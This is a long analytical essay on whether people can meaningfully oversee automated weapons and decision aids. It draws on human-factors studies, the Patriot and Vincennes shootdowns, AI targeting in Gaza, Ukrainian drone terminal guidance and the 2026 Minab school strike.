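Sudden changes in the number of machines may make this worse. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy, but adding eight reduced it. After small reductions in swarm size, participants still reported a higher workload than the number of drones would explain.

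The experiment was small and involved no weapons, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often report a missing drone automatically. Still, the experiment suggests that a commander who sends eight more drones to help in a crisis may make the supervisor less able to follow any of them.

One remedy is to put another program between the operator and the machines. US Army researchers tested one called RoboLeader, which monitored a group of robots and suggested new routes. Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2013) report in *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* that people with this assistant rerouted up to eight robots around unexpected obstacles faster than people without it. But the operator then has to know when the assistant is wrong, which brings back the problem of automation bias.

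### Resuming a task after automation

People who watch a machine do a task may be slow to take it over. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this "out-of-the-loop" problem by giving people a navigation task and the help of an expert system (a program that applies stored rules), which then failed. Low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program worked. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had gone from actively working through the task to passively receiving its results.

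Twenty years later, when Endsley was the US Air Force's chief scientist, *Autonomous Horizons* described two delays. Supervisors are slow to detect that something has gone wrong, and then slow to diagnose it. Their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. An operator who has watched a drone circle for four hours is far past that point when the bus appears.

Better software may not solve this. Schraagen concedes that better automation makes operators less likely to take over, a problem called the automation conundrum. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) links this problem to a fall in operators' situational awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels of automation, which leave people an active part of the task, as a way to keep operators involved and reduce the problem.

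The newest measurements come mostly from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. In one analysis of 520 cases, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a car designed for the average driver gives them too little time.

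Earlier warning does not always help drivers take back control. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over quickly but poorly after a very short warning, and may treat a very early one as a false alarm. In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted their drivers only about half a second before drifting out of the lane.

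The car studies are good evidence that takeover times vary a lot, but they don't establish how long a particular naval crew would need. The average driver's 2.7 seconds is well under the ship's nine, but a driver who has touched the brake has only begun to respond, whereas the officer must correctly judge what the object is. On the other hand, the officer is trained and on watch, while the driver may have been watching a film.

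One of the Army experiments gives defenders more direct support. In a simulation, robots met pedestrians and software chose how to respond, correctly in either 60% or 90% of cases. Depending on the condition, the software acted alone, needed an operator's consent for each action, or acted unless the operator overrode it. Operators did best overall when they could override the software but didn't have to approve each action. They could correct the less reliable software and lost little of the more reliable software's accuracy.

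Operators who had to consent to every action too often second-guessed the software when it was right. They performed worse with this arrangement than with the fully automatic one, but trusted it more. These results count against the common assumption that a human in the loop, who must approve each action, is always a stronger safeguard than a human on the loop, who supervises and can veto. But Barnes and colleagues also report that operators' overrides could be counterproductive in a companion experiment set in a scale model of an Iraqi city, so a veto is valuable only if people use it in the right cases.

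### Whether skills fade

An operator who takes over in time must also be able to do the job. The best-known recent evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study of four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to point out possible growths. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

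Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. The two groups of patients differed, and statistical adjustment may not have removed all of the effect of those differences. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

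A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

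Both studies' findings may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be encouraging for an army with months to retrain. But a gunner whose software fails during a battle is in the position of the Polish doctors, who switched between working with AI and without it.

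Both studies are civilian, and finding a polyp is very different from judging a target. An army could make a similar comparison by testing how well the same crews shoot by hand before they receive a new system and after a year with it. Soldiers might lose more skill than doctors, because doctors examine patients every week and most crews seldom fire. Navies have already faced this problem in navigation. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

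Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose a crew hits 70% of its targets by hand and 85% with a machine, but only 60% by hand after a year of relying on the machine. If the machine works for a share *q* of the time, the crew does better with it on average when

85*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 70,

which is true for any *q* above 0.4. So a machine that works only half the time would still raise the crew's average. The average hides something, though, because the enemy has some choice over when the machine stops working, and will prefer the moment when the crew most needs to hit.

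### An attack, a mission and an army

Defenders and critics can both be right about reversibility if they mean different things by it. A person might want to call off one attack, such as a drone's dive towards the truck, within seconds. A commander might want to end a mission and bring twenty drones home, which takes minutes or hours. A government might want its army to stop depending on the machines, which could take years.

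Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A commander who cannot stop a missile in flight may still be able to cancel every launch planned for tomorrow. An officer may be able to veto every target that software proposes, even if the army can no longer find targets without the software.

In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and a headquarters has kept 20 analysts who can each prepare five a day by hand. The commander has full authority to switch the software off, but that would cut the supply of targets by 90%. Few commanders would do that in the middle of a war because they suspected the error rate had risen. Hiring and training more analysts would make the choice easier, but the army probably bought the software partly to avoid that expense.

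Dependence alone does not defeat the argument that robotic weapons are just tools, because armies also depend on trucks, radios and satellites, which are plainly tools. Target-recommendation software is a harder case because analysts who have lost their skills may be unable to check its proposals, whereas soldiers who are no longer used to marching can still tell when a truck has broken down.

### What defenders can offer

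Engineers can design an abort function that works without a link. The drone attacks only while it receives a signal to continue, and turns away when the signal stops. Jamming then prevents the attack instead of the recall, so this design would have saved the people on the bus. But an enemy with a cheap jammer can also protect every truck, so an army under heavy jamming has a strong reason to remove the function.

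Limits on time and area also need no link, and they reduce how often anyone has to recall the weapon. Suppose civilian vehicles pass a target at random, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives within five minutes of launch is about 8%, and within 40 minutes it is about 49%. A short time limit therefore avoids many of the situations that would require a recall. Limits on area help a commander choose a place with less traffic.

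Boulanin and colleagues support such limits but do not think they are enough everywhere. They argue that where civilians are close and circumstances change quickly, a user cannot foresee an attack's effects from planning assumptions alone and also needs to supervise the weapon in real time.

Manual drills, which fit the French committee's advice on training, address the operator's skills, and the Norwegian trial gives some hope that people keep or recover them. But an announced exercise in shooting by hand would test only part of what a takeover requires. A better drill would make the software fail without warning, late in a long, quiet watch, and record how many seconds the crew takes to assume control and how often it then makes the right decision.

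Such drills would also show commanders how long their crews need to step in, which studies of drivers cannot. If a crew usually needs twelve seconds and a certain missile leaves nine, the crew's veto will come too late. The commander then has to decide before the fight whether and where to leave the system in automatic mode.

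## What accident inquiries found

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews were at their posts and had the power to hold fire, so these cases show that human control can fail even when people formally have it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot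 works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

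The battery's crew could check the contact with an identification system that sends a coded query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.

This check was less independent than it seems, because Patriot's software had already used the lack of a reply as one reason to classify the aircraft as a missile. The crew needed information from another source, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped them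 recognise a friendly aircraft.

The rules let a battery fire in self-defence without approval from higher up, and the board found that the crew had followed them. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

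In early April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

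The standby order was meant to give people more control, but it also changed what a routine command did. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because he thinks the board used hindsight to judge that the evidence had been clear enough. If he is right, the abort function worked but was of little use to a director who had no reason to think the target was false.

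### Design, training and confidence

The British board blamed Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, says testers had already found that Patriot could make this kind of mistake, but the army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in training. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's identification equipment had performed poorly in the war, as it had in earlier exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

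Ding thinks the answer lies in how the Pentagon buys software. Officials and contractors fix the requirements early, and operators try the system only when it is nearly finished and expensive to change. Hawley told Ding that an insect could land on one early Patriot control panel and change the settings. The army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

Training made the design faults more dangerous. The British board found that instructors taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. Hawley traces this trust to the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles and the army was very pleased with its performance. The army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. Twelve years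 later, a specialist on the army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

This is some of the best evidence for the feedback reply. The institution changed at least as much as the operators did. Because the machine appeared to work well, the institution prepared its operators less, and then taught them not to doubt the machine. Hawley had predicted the disaster he describes, which may colour his account, but the British board also criticised the training.

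Defenders of the tool argument can point to the rest of the board's findings. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the faulty transponder, flight routes that took no account of where the Patriots were, and misleading instructions to aircrew. Similar failures could lead soldiers with a hand-aimed gun to shoot down an aircraft. Hawley calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that very complex systems inevitably produce. Ding objects that most of the problems were well known and that someone could have dealt with them. If so, the shootdowns don't refute the tool argument, but they make it depend on armies fixing known faults.

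### Whether the remedies worked

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during that war. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software had let a Scud through, killing 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia.

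The army also increased oversight of firing decisions and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, which now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But the courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still move to other jobs before they become proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. This suggests the changes had not solved the problem, though without error rates nobody can say whether they had reduced it.

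The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the battery. Ding doubts that this would have helped much in 2003, when operators had too little time and information to overrule the system. Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

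Some remedies don't depend on the crew staying alert. The head of the air force command that reviewed the British inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's transponder after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail. In 2018, Defense News' *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* reported that Raytheon was updating the look of Patriot's visual controls for the first time in decades.

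### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, which combines radar, displays and missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the system's recordings. Aegis had detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The system correctly recorded that the aircraft climbed steadily, stayed within a civilian air corridor and transmitted a civilian code.

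The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking. The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats, the crew had received intelligence warnings of trouble that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Early on, an operator saw a military code on a separate identification display and announced an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on the console, but the identification display kept picking up signals from the area around the airfield until someone moved its range setting by hand. Another crew member then labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screen that the commanders shared.

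In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without looking at his console, which would have shown the correct altitude. "I had no reason to doubt them", the adviser said of those who gave the reports. The captain was following the gunboats on his own display and relied on what he heard.

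Captain Will Rogers had the authority to fire and turned the key himself. He had first asked his superior on another ship, who agreed but told him to warn the aircraft. The superior had no usable live data link and could not check the report. Fogarty says the superior agreed partly because he had confidence in Aegis.

### Correct data and a wrong decision

Too much trust in the machine does not fully explain what happened on the Vincennes. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis, so defenders of Aegis can fairly say that more trust in it might have saved 290 lives. But Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking US officer, noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Even with the right altitude, someone still had to judge what the aircraft was.

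Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that it alone settled the decision, given the unanswered radio warnings and the aircraft's course towards the ship. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the error came from "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way may unconsciously distort what they see to fit that belief. Later researchers cited by Ding put more weight on overload and awkward displays. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the consoles did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued loudly for such an indicator.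 His managers had some reasonable objections, including limited space and the risk of giving operators too much information.

Another possible cause is a mix-up of track numbers. Aegis had changed the airliner's number and, according to one later reconstruction, reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft far away. Anyone who asked for data on the old number would then have received data on the wrong aircraft. This explanation remains disputed because Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks over the ship's data link.

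The case supports a broader form of the feedback reply, in which a machine can mislead people even when it makes no error. The F-14 label began as one operator's mistake and then appeared on an official screen, where Crist described it as "a positive, authoritative identification". The superior on the other ship trusted Aegis but heard only the crew's interpretation of what it showed. Still, much of this could have happened with older equipment, because frightened people also pass on rumours and defer to their colleagues.

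The USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles to the east, tracked the same airliner, and its captain judged that it was no threat. Some of his crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. The comparison with the Vincennes is useful but imperfect, because the airliner was not flying towards the Sides. On the Vincennes, one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, and the attack went ahead.

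Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, far more than the nine seconds in the earlier example of a ship under missile attack. Someone could have checked the altitude in a moment, and more time would have helped only if the crew had used some of it to look at the data.

Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens and investigating how to make the identification display follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted exercises in which some practice targets fly like airliners. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. These remedies address the crew's problem better than a general warning against trusting machines would. Such a warning might have made people even less likely to consult the correct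 data.

### Air defence more widely

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines these cases alongside the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner, Flight 752, in January 2020. It also catalogues the automated features of air defence systems and describes the challenges in these cases as "inherent to human-machine interaction". The comparison shows that such failures are not confined to one manufacturer or army. But because Bode and Watts chose the cases for their terrible outcomes, it cannot show that such outcomes are more likely with automation than with manual control.

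E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* applies Bode and Huelss's argument about norms to air defence. It asks whether anyone can meaningfully supervise a system like the Russian S-400, which can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once. After Patriot's fatal errors, the US Air Force took away the batteries' freedom to fire, and according to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, so the paper goes too far when it argues that nobody questioned the weapon's use. But armies did keep Patriot, and they still had the difficult job of supervising it.

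### What nobody counted

Recordings make inquiries much more reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public Flight 655 had been diving outside its air corridor. The Vincennes' recorded data showed that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor. Without those data, the crew's sincere but false memories might have become the official account.

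Investigators also choose how far back to trace the causes of an accident. Ding found more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page Vincennes report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Ding says that military boards tend to avoid questions of design because their members don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. A report may therefore blame the crew because investigators didn't look further back, at the system's design.

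Inquiries cannot establish how often crews corrected the machine and prevented an accident. Suppose Patriot misclassified two friendly aircraft in 2003 and its crews caught neither mistake. Their catch rate, *c* in the earlier calculations, would be zero. If it misclassified 200 and they caught 198, *c* would be 99%. In both cases two aircraft would be shot down, and investigators could write the same two reports.

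Some evidence suggests that close calls were common. One American pilot said Patriot radars locked on to coalition aircraft "on a regular basis". On 25 March 2003, an F-16 pilot responded to such a lock by destroying the radar with a missile. Most of these locks did not lead to a launch, but it is unclear whether the crews recognised a friendly aircraft or the software dropped the target on its own. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents, including the F-16 strike, among Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That is a quarter of the engagements, but the count excludes every time a crew looked at a supposed target and held fire.

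Aegis recorded which buttons its operators pressed, and investigators studied those records because 290 people had died. A navy could study the same kind of record from ordinary watches to count how often crews rejected a wrong identification and how often they never checked it.

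## What reports from recent wars show

Armies at war rarely publish records of how their officers handled a machine's output, so outsiders have to rely on anonymous soldiers, official denials, company claims and what investigators can learn from satellite images and missile fragments. There is still enough public evidence to examine three cases: Israel's targeting software in Gaza, attack drones in Ukraine, and the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

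### Lists of buildings and people in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used at least two target-recommendation systems in Gaza. Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", suggests buildings and other objects that an armed group may be using, and Lavender suggests people. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, reports that Habsora produces up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts produced about 50 a year. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, gave the same figures in 2023.

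Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such software. By their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point it marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% were right. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists.

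Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a targeted man came home, and many strikes hit family houses.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. The army did not attack everyone it had marked, so this figure is not a count of wrongful deaths. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. Fortune (2024) notes that the data used to build the system included some civil defence workers, which could have made other rescue workers look like fighters.

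The reported check could catch very few of these errors. The catch rate *c* from the earlier calculation could not exceed the share of wrongly marked people who were women. If nine in ten were men, even a perfectly attentive officer who checked only the target's sex would have missed 90% of the errors.

Whether officers had time to review every name depends on what a review involves. At ten minutes a name, 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts could review 37,000 names in about 15 days. If each name took a full day's research, they would need two years. There were therefore too many names to investigate each person properly, but not so many that reviews had to stop at 20 seconds.

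The six officers' accounts are more credible because they had first-hand knowledge and several described conduct that reflects badly on themselves. But Fortune could not verify their claims, and officers who talk to a magazine critical of the war may not be typical. The 20-second figure also comes from memory rather than measurement.

### The military's denial

In its response to the Guardian, also from April 2024, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. A longer statement, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes a procedure in which Habsora suggests an object, an analyst independently examines the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under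 this procedure, a name in Lavender cannot by itself make someone a target.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, compares the two accounts and finds that in both, the software recommends targets but does not fire, and a person has to approve each one. The systems therefore pass the formal test of human approval. Human pilots also flew the aircraft that dropped the bombs. The accounts conflict over how much work the person did before approving a target.

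The IDF's statements are good evidence of its written rules but much weaker evidence that tired officers followed them in October 2023. Neither statement includes an average review time or the share of suggestions that analysts rejected. The military could probably calculate both figures from its logs.

Later research has not settled the matter. Human Rights Watch (2024) found it impossible to document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Without that information, nobody outside the military can trace a particular death to Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. This is plausible, but it is a judgement based on press reports, not on measurements of officers.

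### Who loosened the limits in Gaza

The officers say that people, rather than the software, loosened the limits on targeting. Before this war, by their account, the army bombed private homes only when targeting senior militants. It then began bombing the homes of fighters of every rank, and needed far more names than analysts could supply. Superiors constantly pressed officers to find more targets, and on days with too few, officers lowered the score needed to count someone as a target. A lower threshold adds people who resemble militants less, so it probably also adds errors.

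The army also accepted more civilian deaths. +972's sources said that officers were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and reported in December 2024 that an order issued within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said that its methods were lawful. It says elsewhere that officers assess expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

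The order came about two weeks before officers received approval to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, so the higher accepted level of harm can't be an effect of working with those lists. The 20-second review was also partly a policy. An officer who skips a check that nobody requires is following headquarters' rules and may have no bias towards the machine.

An officer could in principle have called off most of these attacks until the aircraft released its bomb. Some of +972's sources said that hours could pass between the alert that a man was home and the strike, and that the army sometimes destroyed a house after he had left it. In those cases officers had the time and authority to cancel the strike, but nobody checked again whether the man was home.

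The most direct evidence that the machine changed someone's judgement is a remark by one of the officers, who had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. The officer said the machine "did it coldly", and that made it easier. A critic would say this describes weakened restraint, since killing ought to be hard. A defender such as Heller could answer that grieving soldiers would have made worse choices. One person's memory cannot establish whether the machine's influence led to more wrong approvals.

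### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, the software mainly steers small attack drones. A pilot usually flies one by watching live video from its camera. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because jammers tend to be close to the things they protect and a descending drone loses its line of sight to the pilot's antenna. The pilot then loses the picture just before impact, and the drone misses.

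Engineers responded by adding a small computer that completes the approach. The pilot flies to within sight of a target and places a frame around it on the screen. The software stores the pattern inside the frame, finds the same pattern in each new image, and steers to keep it in the centre until the drone hits. A simple tracker cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. More advanced versions add an image-recognition program that classifies vehicles and people and can suggest where to put the frame.

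The reported gains are large. In 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology body, told Reuters that most units hit their targets with 30–50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80%. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Makarchuk's 80% is a forecast by an official who promotes the technology, and neither his figure nor Bondar's comes from a published trial with comparable pilots and targets. There is therefore much more doubt about the size of the improvement than about whether there is one.

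These drones are semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person selected the individual target. They also fit the tool argument well, since the machine has one task, a fixed target and a few seconds to act.

A drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to arrive, and the situation can change in that time. Suppose a truck's crew climb out with their hands up after 10 seconds. If the link still works, the pilot can cancel the lock and turn the drone away. If the link has failed, which is the situation the software was built for, the drone carries on because the first of the five conditions for a recall is missing. Some Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, but that requires a pilot who can see them and still has control.

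The tracker can also go outside its limits without anyone having changed them. If smoke hides the target or a similar vehicle passes in front of it, the software may follow the wrong pattern, and a pilot without video will not know. Drones usually leave no recording of their last seconds when the link is down, so neither army is likely to have a good count of these errors.

Jamming encouraged this kind of autonomy, but both armies also fly drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, often for 10 kilometres or more. The cable can't be jammed, so the pilot keeps the video feed and the controls until impact. However, the spool is heavy, and the cable can snag or break. For an army that wants to be able to call off an attack, the cable is a better response to jamming than autonomy wherever it is long enough.

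### What the software may change in pilots

No public study compares how pilots choose targets with and without this software. If better tracking encourages pilots to commit from farther away, they will decide on less visual evidence, even though a person still selects every target. In a picture 640 pixels wide that covers 120 degrees, a seven-metre truck spans about 21 pixels at 100 metres but only about 4 at 500 metres. A sharper camera or a zoom lens would offset this loss of detail.

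The software also makes pilots easier to replace. Because a computer handles the hardest part of the flight, an army can send pilots to the front with less practice. This helps in a long war, but it leaves fewer pilots who can finish an attack by hand when the tracker fails. Ukrainian manufacturers have an obvious interest in describing only the benefit.

Policies affect pilots too. Ukraine's government awards units points for hits they confirm on video, and units exchange the points for more equipment. A pilot may rush because of this incentive, orders or the drone's abilities, and a higher number of attacks wouldn't be enough to tell which was the cause.

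Strong evidence from Kherson shows that human control alone does not protect civilians. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity there by using drones to attack civilians. The pilots could see their victims on live video and steer the drones up to the moment of the strike. They had almost complete control, and they or their commanders used it to kill civilians. The commission relied on interviews and verified videos, so its findings are much stronger evidence than either army's statements.

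### How far drone autonomy has grown

Claims that drones choose their own targets date back to at least 2023, but the evidence for them is thin. That year the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks without a human operator on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Neither source is independent, since Saker was describing its own product and Ukraine was describing an enemy's. Investigators can tell from captured hardware that a drone carries a powerful computer, but not that it chose what it hit.

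Software for the final approach is better documented, partly because companies sell it openly. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. An order of that size suggests that the feature had moved well beyond experiments, although it does not show how many attacks were completed with the kits.

The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore that drones commonly finish attacks alone after a person has picked the target. Drones can technically pick targets themselves, but the evidence that they do is much weaker. Letting them do so may take little new hardware. If a drone already recognises trucks to help its pilot, a software update could let it attack the first truck it recognises. Whoever controls the updates could loosen the limits on target selection for thousands of drones at once.

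### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented case of the year, though much more is known about its effects than about the decision behind it. Airwars (2026) records at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and lists the dead by name. Munitions specialists identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

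The building was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International (2026) analysed satellite images from December 2025 that show the walled-off school with people in front of it. Reuters found the school's website, with photographs of the pupils, and a local business listing. Other researchers can check this evidence, so it deserves the most confidence of anything in this case. It establishes that the building was recognisably a school, but not how it came to be on a target list.

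The public evidence on this point comes only from leaks. *The New York Times* reported on 11 March that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Investigators also examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame (*The New York Times*, 2026). Semafor reported that people were to blame, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might have revealed the change.

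Later reports complicated this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes a CNN investigation in which three sources said the Pentagon's targeting platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Officers ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The Decoder also reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

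*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's unreleased review of the strike blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline overstates the findings, since AI was one of several causes. But Bloomberg's sources were involved in the review, so their account probably carries more weight than the outside opinions Semafor gathered in March.

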